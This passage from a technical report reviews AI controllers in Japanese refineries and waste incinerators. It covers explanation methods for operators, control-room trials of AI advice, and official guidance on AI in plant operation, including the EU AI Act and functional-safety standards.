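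ENEOS's *Automatic plant operation by Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, the company's page on the project, still named only the two Kawasaki units in August 2026. ENEOS had planned since 2021 to extend the system to other refineries, and since 2023 to sell it to other companies. The page may be out of date, but ENEOS would have good reason to mention a third unit to potential buyers. Preferred Networks, the system's supplier, signed a capital and business alliance with Mitsubishi Heavy Industries on 31 August 2026, according to its announcement *三菱重工とPFN、資本業務提携契約を締結* (2026).

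### Incinerators that repeat operators' corrections

Japanese waste incinerators provide better evidence on controllers built from operators' logged actions. Many burn waste on a moving grate and use the heat to make steam for electricity. An automatic combustion controller adjusts the waste feed and the air, but the heat released can rise sharply when plastic follows wet vegetable scraps. Operators therefore watched the fire and corrected the controller by hand.

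JFE Engineering, which builds and runs such plants, began collecting and analysing their data in 2014. According to the company's *第46回優秀環境装置*, an account of its system for an environmental-equipment award, engineers used the logs of manual interventions to find the conditions that the ordinary controller could no longer handle. They then wrote a program that makes the operators' corrections whenever those conditions occur, adjusting the waste feed, the grate speed and two air flows.

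The program also had to account for what operators saw in the fire. JFE trained an image classifier on past pictures of the flames. It estimates how likely each category is for a new picture, for example 70 percent normal and 30 percent unstable. The program combines these numbers with the plant's measurements, mainly to adjust the feed and the grate. This captures some of the knowledge missing from the sensor records. However, a classifier with fixed categories has to place every picture in one of them, even if a dirty lens makes the picture unlike anything in the training data.

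Apart from the classifier, the design resembles the early kiln controllers, but its conditions come from logs instead of interviews. An engineer could in principle read a condition and judge whether it still makes sense. JFE attributes the improvement to consistency, since operators used different criteria and sometimes acted late, while the program applies the same conditions every time.

At the first plant, in Niigata, carbon monoxide averaged 1.3 parts per million in July 2019, down from 2.7 in July 2018 under the old system. Ammonia use fell by 30 percent, while levels of nitrogen oxides, which the ammonia controls, stayed the same. Over the year, electricity generated per tonne of waste rose by 4 percent. These are the company's own figures, and a difference in the waste between the two summers could explain part of the improvement. *Automatic plant operation utilizing AI and big data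 analysis in waste-to-energy plants* (Kojima, 2021) reports that JFE was using the system at six plants.

Hitachi Zosen, now called Kanadevia, built models that make predictions instead of copying operators' corrections. *Further Stability of Waste to Energy Plants* (Ise, Nishihara and colleagues, 2023) describes three models that correct the ordinary combustion controller. The first uses sensor data to predict poor combustion several minutes or more ahead. The second uses the pressure difference across the layer of waste to judge its thickness and correct the feed before the waste runs short. The third uses video of the last few tens of minutes to predict what the fire will look like five minutes ahead.

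The company ran the combined system for about 73 days in the winter of 2022–23. To measure its effect, the researchers selected about 21 of those days and compared them with about 20 days from the previous winter that had similar waste and steam production:

| | Ordinary control | With the three models |
|---|---|---|
| Manual interventions per day | 55.9 | 7.6 |
| Minutes per day with steam more than 8 percent below target | 25.5 | 10.7 |

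Matching the days makes this a fairer comparison than JFE's, although the crew and the equipment may still have changed between winters.

The number of interventions does not reliably measure how well the plant is running. In a separate three-day test, an earlier version that used only the first model needed 10.2 interventions a day, but steam was low for 20.4 minutes a day. The tests took place on different days, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the earlier version removed most of the operators' interventions while improving the steam supply much less. Operators may intervene less because the plant needs less help, because they trust the system, or because they do not want to disturb a trial.

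Short tests can also miss rare failures. The earlier version had missed no warnings in an evaluation covering only 0.9 days of running, but Ise and colleagues report that it occasionally misjudged the fire when the waste changed suddenly or lay unevenly on the grate. They added the other two models for this reason.

### Fewer operators and less practice

JFE and ENEOS have different reasons for automating. JFE often runs a plant under contract for about 20 years after building it, and *Automated Incinerator Operation Technology for Waste to Energy Plants* (Kojima and Suzuki, 2021) says that builders with such contracts want to run plants with fewer people. JFE estimates that its system cuts staff costs by 40 percent and total running costs by 30 percent, but raises system maintenance costs by 10 percent. A company that runs a plant for 20 years has a strong incentive to keep the controller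 working, but a town that later hires another company could lose it, like the cement plants that lost their expert systems when they changed owners.

Mitsubishi Heavy Industries has gone further in reducing staff. *Labor Savings Achieved through Application of MaiDAS®* (Hino, Chiba and colleagues, 2026) describes a plant with four incinerators where the group's automated system started in October 2024. The system ran for 94 percent of operating hours and reduced manual operations by about 76 percent. In January 2025 the plant reduced staffing to one operator per shift.

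At 94 percent, each incinerator would run without the system for nearly an hour and a half a day on average. One operator may be able to manage that if it affects one incinerator at a time. A failure that stopped the system on all four would be much harder to manage. If each incinerator then needed about 56 corrections a day, the rate under ordinary control in Hitachi Zosen's trial, the operator would have to make one about every six minutes while also dealing with the failure.

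Remote staff could help if the connection still worked. Mitsubishi Heavy Industries Environmental & Chemical Engineering's *AI Remote Monitoring and Operational Support System MaiDAS®* (2021) presents remote support as a response to the shortage of experienced operators. Automation is also spreading to other jobs on site. Ihara and Takaoka's (2025) review of Japanese incinerator makers describes remote operation of waste cranes.

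ENEOS says it aims for stable operation that does not depend on operators' varying skill, at a time when experienced operators are becoming scarce. This is reasonable for routine work, where product quality should not depend on who is on shift. But when the controller fails, the outcome may depend on individual skill more than before, because the operators have had less practice. ENEOS's slides for METI include a roadmap to a refinery that runs automatically while people monitor it, a role Bainbridge warned that people perform poorly.

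In a progress report to a safety council, ENEOS (2024) lists automatic control during anomalies and full automation of plant operation as separate items in its action plan. Until automatic control during anomalies works reliably, the company needs operators who can handle an upset, even if the controller runs the plant the rest of the time. In its announcements about the Kawasaki system, ENEOS does not mention regular manual running or simulator practice.

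Automation also leaves fewer human examples for training future controllers. The crude oil controller has been in use since January 2024, so recent records mostly show its own valve moves. If ENEOS modifies the unit and needs to retrain the controller, it will have few examples of operators running the modified unit. The controller's own records may still be useful, as such records were in the building trials with Trane, if its moves varied enough.

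The remaining manual interventions are especially valuable because each one shows when an operator thought the controller needed correcting. Hitachi Zosen's test plant still had between seven and eight a day, so asking operators to record a reason for each would take little time.

In the table, "not stated" means that the announcements, papers and abstracts named above do not give the information.

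| System | Learned from | What it controls | Who can switch it off | Who retrains it | Public evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ENEOS and Preferred Networks, Kawasaki | Past sensor values and valve operations, plus simulated data | 9 valves on the butadiene unit and 13 on the crude oil unit | Not stated | Not stated; the two companies developed it together | Company announcements with graphs, but no figures for savings |
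| JFE Engineering | Logs of manual interventions and past flame images | Waste feed, grate speed and two air flows | Not stated; the ordinary combustion controller stays in place | Not stated; JFE developed it and runs plants that use it | Emissions for one month before and after at one plant, and power output for a year |
| Hitachi Zosen (Kanadevia) | Sensor data and video of the fire | Corrections to the waste feed, grate and air | Not stated; operators can still intervene | Not stated; the company's development centre built it | Technical paper comparing about 20 matched days from each of two winters |
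| Mitsubishi Heavy Industries, MaiDAS | Not stated | Combustion in four incinerators, including steam flow and flue-gas concentrations | Not stated | Not stated; Mitsubishi set it up through remote analysis and adjustments on site | Company technical paper with hours in use, manual operations and staffing at one plant |

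## Explanations for operators and official guidance, 2020 to 2026

Operators who seldom run a plant by hand need another way to understand the controller that runs it. Some researchers build learned controllers from parts that operators can already read, while others add explanations to controllers that nobody can read. Ministries, security agencies and standards bodies have also begun to issue guidance on AI for plant owners.

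### A written recipe with learned numbers

Many chemical plants work in batches. A written recipe gives the steps for each phase, and PID loops carry them out. Experts usually choose the recipe's numbers by trial and error and then keep them fixed. *Optimizing Operation Recipes with Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Interpretable Control* keeps the written steps and uses reinforcement learning to choose the numbers.

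The example is a simulated reactor that turns a monomer into a polymer. A jacket and an external heat exchanger heat or cool it. The recipe has three phases and 14 numbers:

| Phase | Numbers for the controls | When the phase ends |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | How fast the feed increases, the reactor's temperature setpoint, and two gains for the temperature controller | When the total mass reaches a chosen value |
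| 2 | The same four, plus a maximum feed rate | When the feed reaches its maximum or a chosen time has passed |
| 3 | The temperature setpoint and the two gains | When 99 percent of the monomer has reacted |

Before each phase, a neural network reads the reactor's state and the numbers chosen so far, and picks the next numbers one at a time. The PID loops then run the whole phase without the network. The network therefore makes 14 choices per batch. A network that set the feed and cooling directly made about 400, judging from its published error counts.

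Having fewer choices made training much easier. The researchers trained 288 versions of the direct controller, and only 58 finished all 50 test batches within the five-hour limit. The best of these still broke a process limit in 1.54 percent of the states it passed through, and was slower than a hand-tuned recipe. The learned recipes finished more than an hour faster than the hand-tuned one on average and broke no limits. This result is encouraging, but 50 batches are weak evidence about rare failures, because a controller that broke a limit in one batch in 20 would still have about an 8 percent chance of completing all 50 without a violation.

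An MPC with an exact model of the reactor was even faster. The researchers used it as a benchmark because a real plant rarely has an exact model and may not be able to solve a detailed one in time.

At the start of a phase, an operator can read how fast the feed will rise, what temperature the reactor should hold and what will end the phase. The operator can then predict the controller's behaviour for much of the next hour, which would be impossible from a display of a neural network's weights. An engineer can also restrict each number to a range that experts have approved.

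A readable recipe also makes mistakes easier to spot, as with the early kiln rules. In the paper's table, the third phase begins by closing the feed, but in the text the feed continues at a constant rate until the batch ends, a discrepancy that anyone who runs such a reactor would question.

The recipe does not include reasons for the network's numbers, so an operator might see that the temperature setpoint is 2 °C higher than in the last batch, but not why. The gains are harder to judge than the temperature because their effect depends on how the reactor responds. The researchers did not test whether operators could follow the learned recipes. They plan to try the method on a real process.

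Continuous plants can use the same idea. Many of the learned controllers for basic loops in the survey by Bloor and colleagues add to a PID controller instead of replacing it. McClement and colleagues trained a program on many simulated processes so that it could quickly tune the PID loop of a new one. Bloor's group built the PID structure into a neural network. A site engineer can still check any single valve move in such a loop by arithmetic, provided the display shows the gains in use at that moment, because the program may keep changing them and old gains would give the wrong answer.

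### Explaining a controller after training

In *Trustworthy and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Energy-Efficient Process Control*, Bezold, Wagner and colleagues (2025) explain a network that runs the compressors of a factory's compressed-air system. They trained it in a simulator to keep the air near a reference pressure at the lowest electricity cost. The network used about 4 percent less energy than the installed controller.

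They fed the network invented situations, such as a range of pressures combined with rising demand, and recorded what it did. They then measured how much its output changed when one input changed slightly. A small change can miss a threshold. If a compressor starts when the pressure falls below 6.5 bar, moving from 6.8 to 6.7 bar has no effect, although 6.4 bar would start it. The invented situations can reveal such thresholds because they cover a wider range.

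They also used SHAP, a method that estimates how much each input contributed to a decision. It reveals the inputs one at a time, in every possible order, and averages how much each one changes the result. In an invented example, a controller runs the compressors at 50 percent of capacity on average but is now running them at 85 percent. The expected load would be 60 percent given only the pressure and 65 percent given only the demand forecast.

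| Order | Added by the pressure | Added by the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Pressure first | 60 − 50 = 10 | 85 − 60 = 25 |
| Forecast first | 85 − 65 = 20 | 65 − 50 = 15 |
| Average | 15 | 20 |

The operator would learn that output is 35 points above average, 15 because of the pressure and 20 because of the forecast. In the real analysis, pressure and forecast also influenced the decisions most, while the state of each compressor mattered less. An engineer would hope for this result because it suggests that the network acts on the right signals.

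SHAP explains the controller's response to its readings, whether or not those readings are accurate. If the pressure gauge reads too low, SHAP will correctly attribute the extra output to the low pressure reading, and an operator may find that explanation reassuring. The explanation could also help by showing the operator which gauge to compare with another.

Such an analysis can also fail to reveal a gap in the controller's goals. The published reward penalizes energy use, frequent switching and pressure above the reference, but not pressure below it. With that formula alone, a controller would score best by leaving every compressor off. Something else in the simulator must prevent this, and an engineer at the site would need to know what it is. Bezold and colleagues call for more research on rare and hostile conditions before anyone uses such controllers where safety depends on them. Their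 method does not include having operators try the explanations.

### Asking the controller questions

SHAP charts mean little to people who have never used them. *TalkToAgent* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses language models as an intermediary between the operator and the charts. Its test case is a laboratory system in which two pumps feed four connected water tanks, and a learned controller holds the levels in the lower two.

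One language model reads the question and selects a method of analysis, and another explains the resulting chart in words. Three more write, check and correct any code that the analysis needs. The system can answer questions of several kinds:

- For "Why did you raise the voltage?", it uses a version of SHAP.
- For "What do you expect to gain?", it simulates the future and divides the expected reward by goal and by time. At Yokkaichi, a chart of this kind could show whether the controller was letting the level move in order to save steam.
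- For "What if you had kept the pump at 4 volts?", it simulates that choice and compares the results. It can also replace the controller with a simple rule, such as switching a pump on and off.

An operator may also ask what would happen if the controller were more cautious. The language model turns that word into a number α and recalculates each action as

new action = previous new action + α × (original action − previous new action)

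If the controller raises a pump from 4 to 6 volts and holds it there, a "cautious" α of 0.5 gives 5, 5.5 and 5.75 volts in the next three steps. An "aggressive" α of 1.5 gives 7, 5.5 and 6.25 volts. But an operator may use "cautious" to mean staying further from a limit, which can require a faster move. In that case, the system's answer would be fluent but would not address the operator's question.

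With GPT-4.1, the system matched 96.7 percent of questions to the right method. This classification accuracy does not measure whether an operator who read the answers could predict the controller's next move. Answers about the future also depend on the simulator. If a pump has failed but the simulator still assumes it works, the explanation will describe what would happen with a working pump.

### Fourteen operators and a sheet of paper

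In *Assessing Explainability in Time Series Models*, Brorsson, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested explanations with 14 control-room operators at a mining company and a pulp mill in Sweden. The model being explained forecasts an important process value and leaves control to the operator, so it is simpler to explain than a controller.

A dashboard showed the forecast, its likely error, the weight the model gave each sensor, and the sensor histories. The researchers covered a new forecast with a sheet of paper and asked each operator to predict it from the explanations. This resembles the prediction test proposed at the start of this report.

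Only four of 13 operators used the explanations to make their prediction. (The paper gives results for seven pulp operators and six miners, but lists six pulp operators and eight miners as participants.) Those four had shown a better grasp of the explanations earlier in the session. The others predicted where the process was going by looking at the sensors they normally use. Some operators used the sensor weights to decide which histories to open.

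Predicting the process is useful, but it is different from understanding the model. While the model is right, a correct prediction of the process is also a correct prediction of the model's output. But when the model is wrong, an operator who relies on the usual sensors may predict the process correctly without knowing what the model will do. Brorsson and colleagues therefore recommend that tests of whether operators understand the model include both correct and incorrect forecasts.

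All eight mining operators struggled to find the information they wanted, and follow-up questions showed that the dashboard left out sensors they normally relied on. The designers had made field visits to learn what operators needed, so a supplier who skips such visits will probably do worse.

### AI advice in a simulated formaldehyde plant

An operator facing a fault may need to know what to do next more than why a controller acted. Researchers in several European countries tested AI advice on what to do next, using a simulated plant that makes formaldehyde from methanol and air (Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues, 2024, *Enhancing Control Room Operator Decision Making*). They recruited 48 volunteers, mostly master's students in chemical engineering. Twenty-three worked with on-screen procedures, and 25 also had a box with AI advice.

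The advice came from a model that engineers built using the plant's physical equations and expected probabilities. The model detected faults, predicted how the process would develop and chose a short procedure. Reinforcement learning refined the numbers in that procedure, such as a new temperature for the cooling water, and the system checked that the result stayed within the model's recommended range.

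Participants handled three faults. In the first, automatic pressure control in the methanol tank failed, and they had to adjust the nitrogen flow by hand. In the second, the nitrogen supply failed, and they had to switch to a slow backup and reduce the pump's power while the backup started. In the third, a cooling fault threatened to overheat the reactor. They could not repair it from the control room, so they had to keep the temperature down until a field operator fixed it.

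The table gives average times for 21 people in each group. "Reaction" is the time until they switched the faulty control to manual. "Response" is the time until they set the nitrogen valve correctly (first fault) or switched to the backup (second fault).

| Fault | Reaction without AI | Reaction with AI | Response without AI | Response with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tank pressure control | 276 s | 107 s | 339 s | 259 s (could be chance) |
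| Nitrogen supply | 267 s | 63 s | 361 s | 155 s |
| Reactor cooling | 190 s | 117 s (could be chance) | Measured differently | Measured differently |

Saving two or three minutes in reacting to a fault is a large gain, but part of it may have come from earlier warning rather than better advice. *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (2024) describes how the AI panel could show the cause of a predicted failure before any alarm sounded. An ordinary alarm set to trigger earlier might have saved some of the same time. The trials had no group that received early warnings without advice, so they cannot separate the two effects.

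*Managing the unexpected* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2025) compared four groups on the same simulator, with usable data from 87 of 92 participants. The first group had unfiltered alarms and paper procedures. The second had prioritised alarms, the third also had on-screen procedures, and the fourth also had AI advice. This study and the earlier one appear to share participants, so its results do not independently confirm the earlier ones.

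Compared with on-screen procedures alone, AI advice helped people deal with both tank faults faster and reduced the number of alarms. It also made their pump settings more accurate during the nitrogen fault. During the cooling fault, which set off an alarm flood, people with the advice acknowledged more alarms but did not perform measurably better. The advice had no detectable effect on the failure rate in any of the three scenarios.

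Prioritising the alarms, a much simpler change, did reduce failures during the alarm flood. This result fits the lesson from Toledo but needs confirmation, because the comparison involved 31 statistical tests, and at the usual threshold one or two would look significant by chance. The accuracy results also need care, because the researchers measured accuracy as an error and entered six missing values as zero, which counts as a perfect score.

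### Less effort or less attention

In a 2024 study by Mietkiewicz and colleagues, frustration was the only one of six workload ratings that was lower with AI advice. Ratings of mental demand, time pressure and effort did not differ significantly between the groups, and neither did the overall score. The paper concludes that the advice reduced workload, but if the six ratings are independent, there is roughly a one in four chance that at least one would appear significant even if the advice changed nothing.

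A later analysis gives better support for a reduction in mental effort. *Physiological Impact Assessment of Decision Support Systems on Control Room Operators* (Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues, 2025) examined 41 participants, apparently from the same experiment. Pupils widen when people think hard, and the AI group's pupils were about 5 to 9 percent smaller after adjustment for each person's pupil size before the first critical alarm. Heart rate, skin temperature and sweating did not differ significantly.

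Smaller pupils may mean that the advice made the task easier, or that people were paying less attention to the plant. The 2024 paper gives some reason to suspect that they were paying less attention. When the researchers interrupted participants with questions about the plant, those with AI advice scored lower on monitoring and intervention. They did not rate their own awareness any lower afterwards, so they may not have noticed the difference. Mietkiewicz and colleagues suggest using the advice mainly when time is short and letting operators work through the normal procedures otherwise.

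That is sensible, but operators must still recognise which situation they are in. The trials also compared AI advice with no AI advice, but did not include a group that received wrong advice. This matters because many students in the space-capsule experiment followed a wrong diagnosis. A formaldehyde trial with a stuck pressure sensor and a confident, mistaken recommendation would reveal more about the risk than another comparison of speed. It would also need experienced operators, since the average age in the 2025 comparison was 25 and most participants had never worked in a control room.

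### What official documents require

Official documents differ in whether they expect operators to understand a controller or only to be able to stop it:

| Document | Must operators understand the controller? | Must they be able to stop it? | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan's guidelines on AI reliability in plant safety | No general rule; owner and supplier decide what each use needs | No general rule | No |
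| Guidance on AI in operational technology from US, Australian and partner agencies | Advises training staff to interpret and check its output | Advises human oversight and a way to run without AI | No |
| EU AI Act, for high-risk systems | They must be able to understand its abilities and limits | Yes | Yes, but it does not list chemical plants as high-risk |
| Functional-safety standards | No; they cover the protection system | No; protection must work without the operator | Usually voluntary, though regulators may treat them as good practice |

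METI produced Japan's *Guidelines on Assessment of AI Reliability in the Field of Plant Safety* (2020, revised in 2021) with the labour ministry and the fire agency. The guidelines start from what the plant needs, such as fewer off-specification batches. The owner and the supplier turn that need into targets for the AI's output, and then into checks on the data, the model and the software. Both companies then have a written record of what they agreed, which helps an engineer who later has to diagnose the controller.

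The method depends on the targets companies choose, and these targets differed between the Yokkaichi and Kawasaki projects. A company could follow the guidelines carefully without testing whether its operators can predict the controller or run the column by hand.

Cybersecurity agencies from the United States, Australia and several partner countries published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* in December 2025. Operational technology means the computers that control physical equipment, such as a DCS. The agencies advise owners to train their staff, to decide whether a task needs AI, to test and govern the system, and to keep people responsible for its decisions. They warn that staff who depend on AI may lose skills they need when it fails. They advise against letting language models make safety decisions.

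This advice deals more directly than the Japanese guidelines with the problem Bainbridge described, but it does not specify how often operators should practise or what they should be able to do. "Keep a person in the loop" could mean an operator who checks each move against other instruments, or one who accepts moves 96 times a day without checking them.

### What the EU law covers

The EU AI Act (2024) is the only law among these documents. Providers of "high-risk" systems must design them so that the people overseeing them can understand their abilities and limits, notice anomalies, interpret and override the output, and stop the system safely. These people should also be aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. The company using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary training and authority. Clear authority would have helped the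 operators at Yokkaichi who phoned to ask whether they could stop the AI.

The Act's list of high-risk uses includes safety components in critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity, but not chemical plants or oil refineries. A controller like the one at Yokkaichi would therefore usually fall outside the list if a European plant installed it. It could still be high-risk if it were a safety component of a product, such as pressure equipment, that EU product law required an outside body to assess.

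Even in a listed sector, an AI qualifies only if it is a safety component. A program that only steadies a waste incinerator's steam output probably would not qualify, even if the incinerator supplies electricity or heat. In a data centre, an AI that controls the fire alarms is a clearer case than one that saves energy on cooling. It is uncertain whether a controller qualifies if it normally saves energy but could endanger people if it failed.

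Under the Act as adopted, the high-risk duties were to apply from 2 August 2026 for the listed uses and from 2 August 2027 for regulated products. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively, at the latest. Companies should check the current consolidated text for the dates, since a plan based on the 2024 version may be out of date.

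The 2024 text also has a weaker duty that does cover chemical plants. Since February 2025, any company that uses AI at work has had to take steps to teach the staff who deal with it enough about AI, although the Commission's proposal would soften this. A general course on AI might satisfy the rule without teaching an operator anything about the column.

### Functional safety and the controller outside it

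Two functional-safety standards, IEC 61508 for electronic safety systems in general and IEC 61511 for process plants, set out how to make a protection system reliable enough for the risk. The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 recommends against using AI to correct faults in safety software at the top three of its four safety levels. The usual approach is to keep a learned controller out of the safety system altogether, as the companies did at Yokkaichi.

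*Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), a technical report from the standards bodies ISO and IEC, covers AI both inside and outside safety functions. It sorts AI technology by whether engineers can apply existing safety standards to it directly, only with extra measures, or not at all. The report sets no requirements. ISO and IEC have been working on a more detailed specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440, to follow it.

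The report also notes that AI outside a safety function can affect it indirectly. For example, suppose a protection system fails to act once in every 100 times that the plant needs it. If the column reaches its trip limit once every ten years under the old controls, the protection will fail to stop an upset about once in 1,000 years. If a learned controller saves steam by running closer to the limit and reaches it once a year, the same protection system will fail to stop an upset about once in 100 years. The owner can detect this change without access to the neural network by counting trips and near-trips before and after installing the controller.
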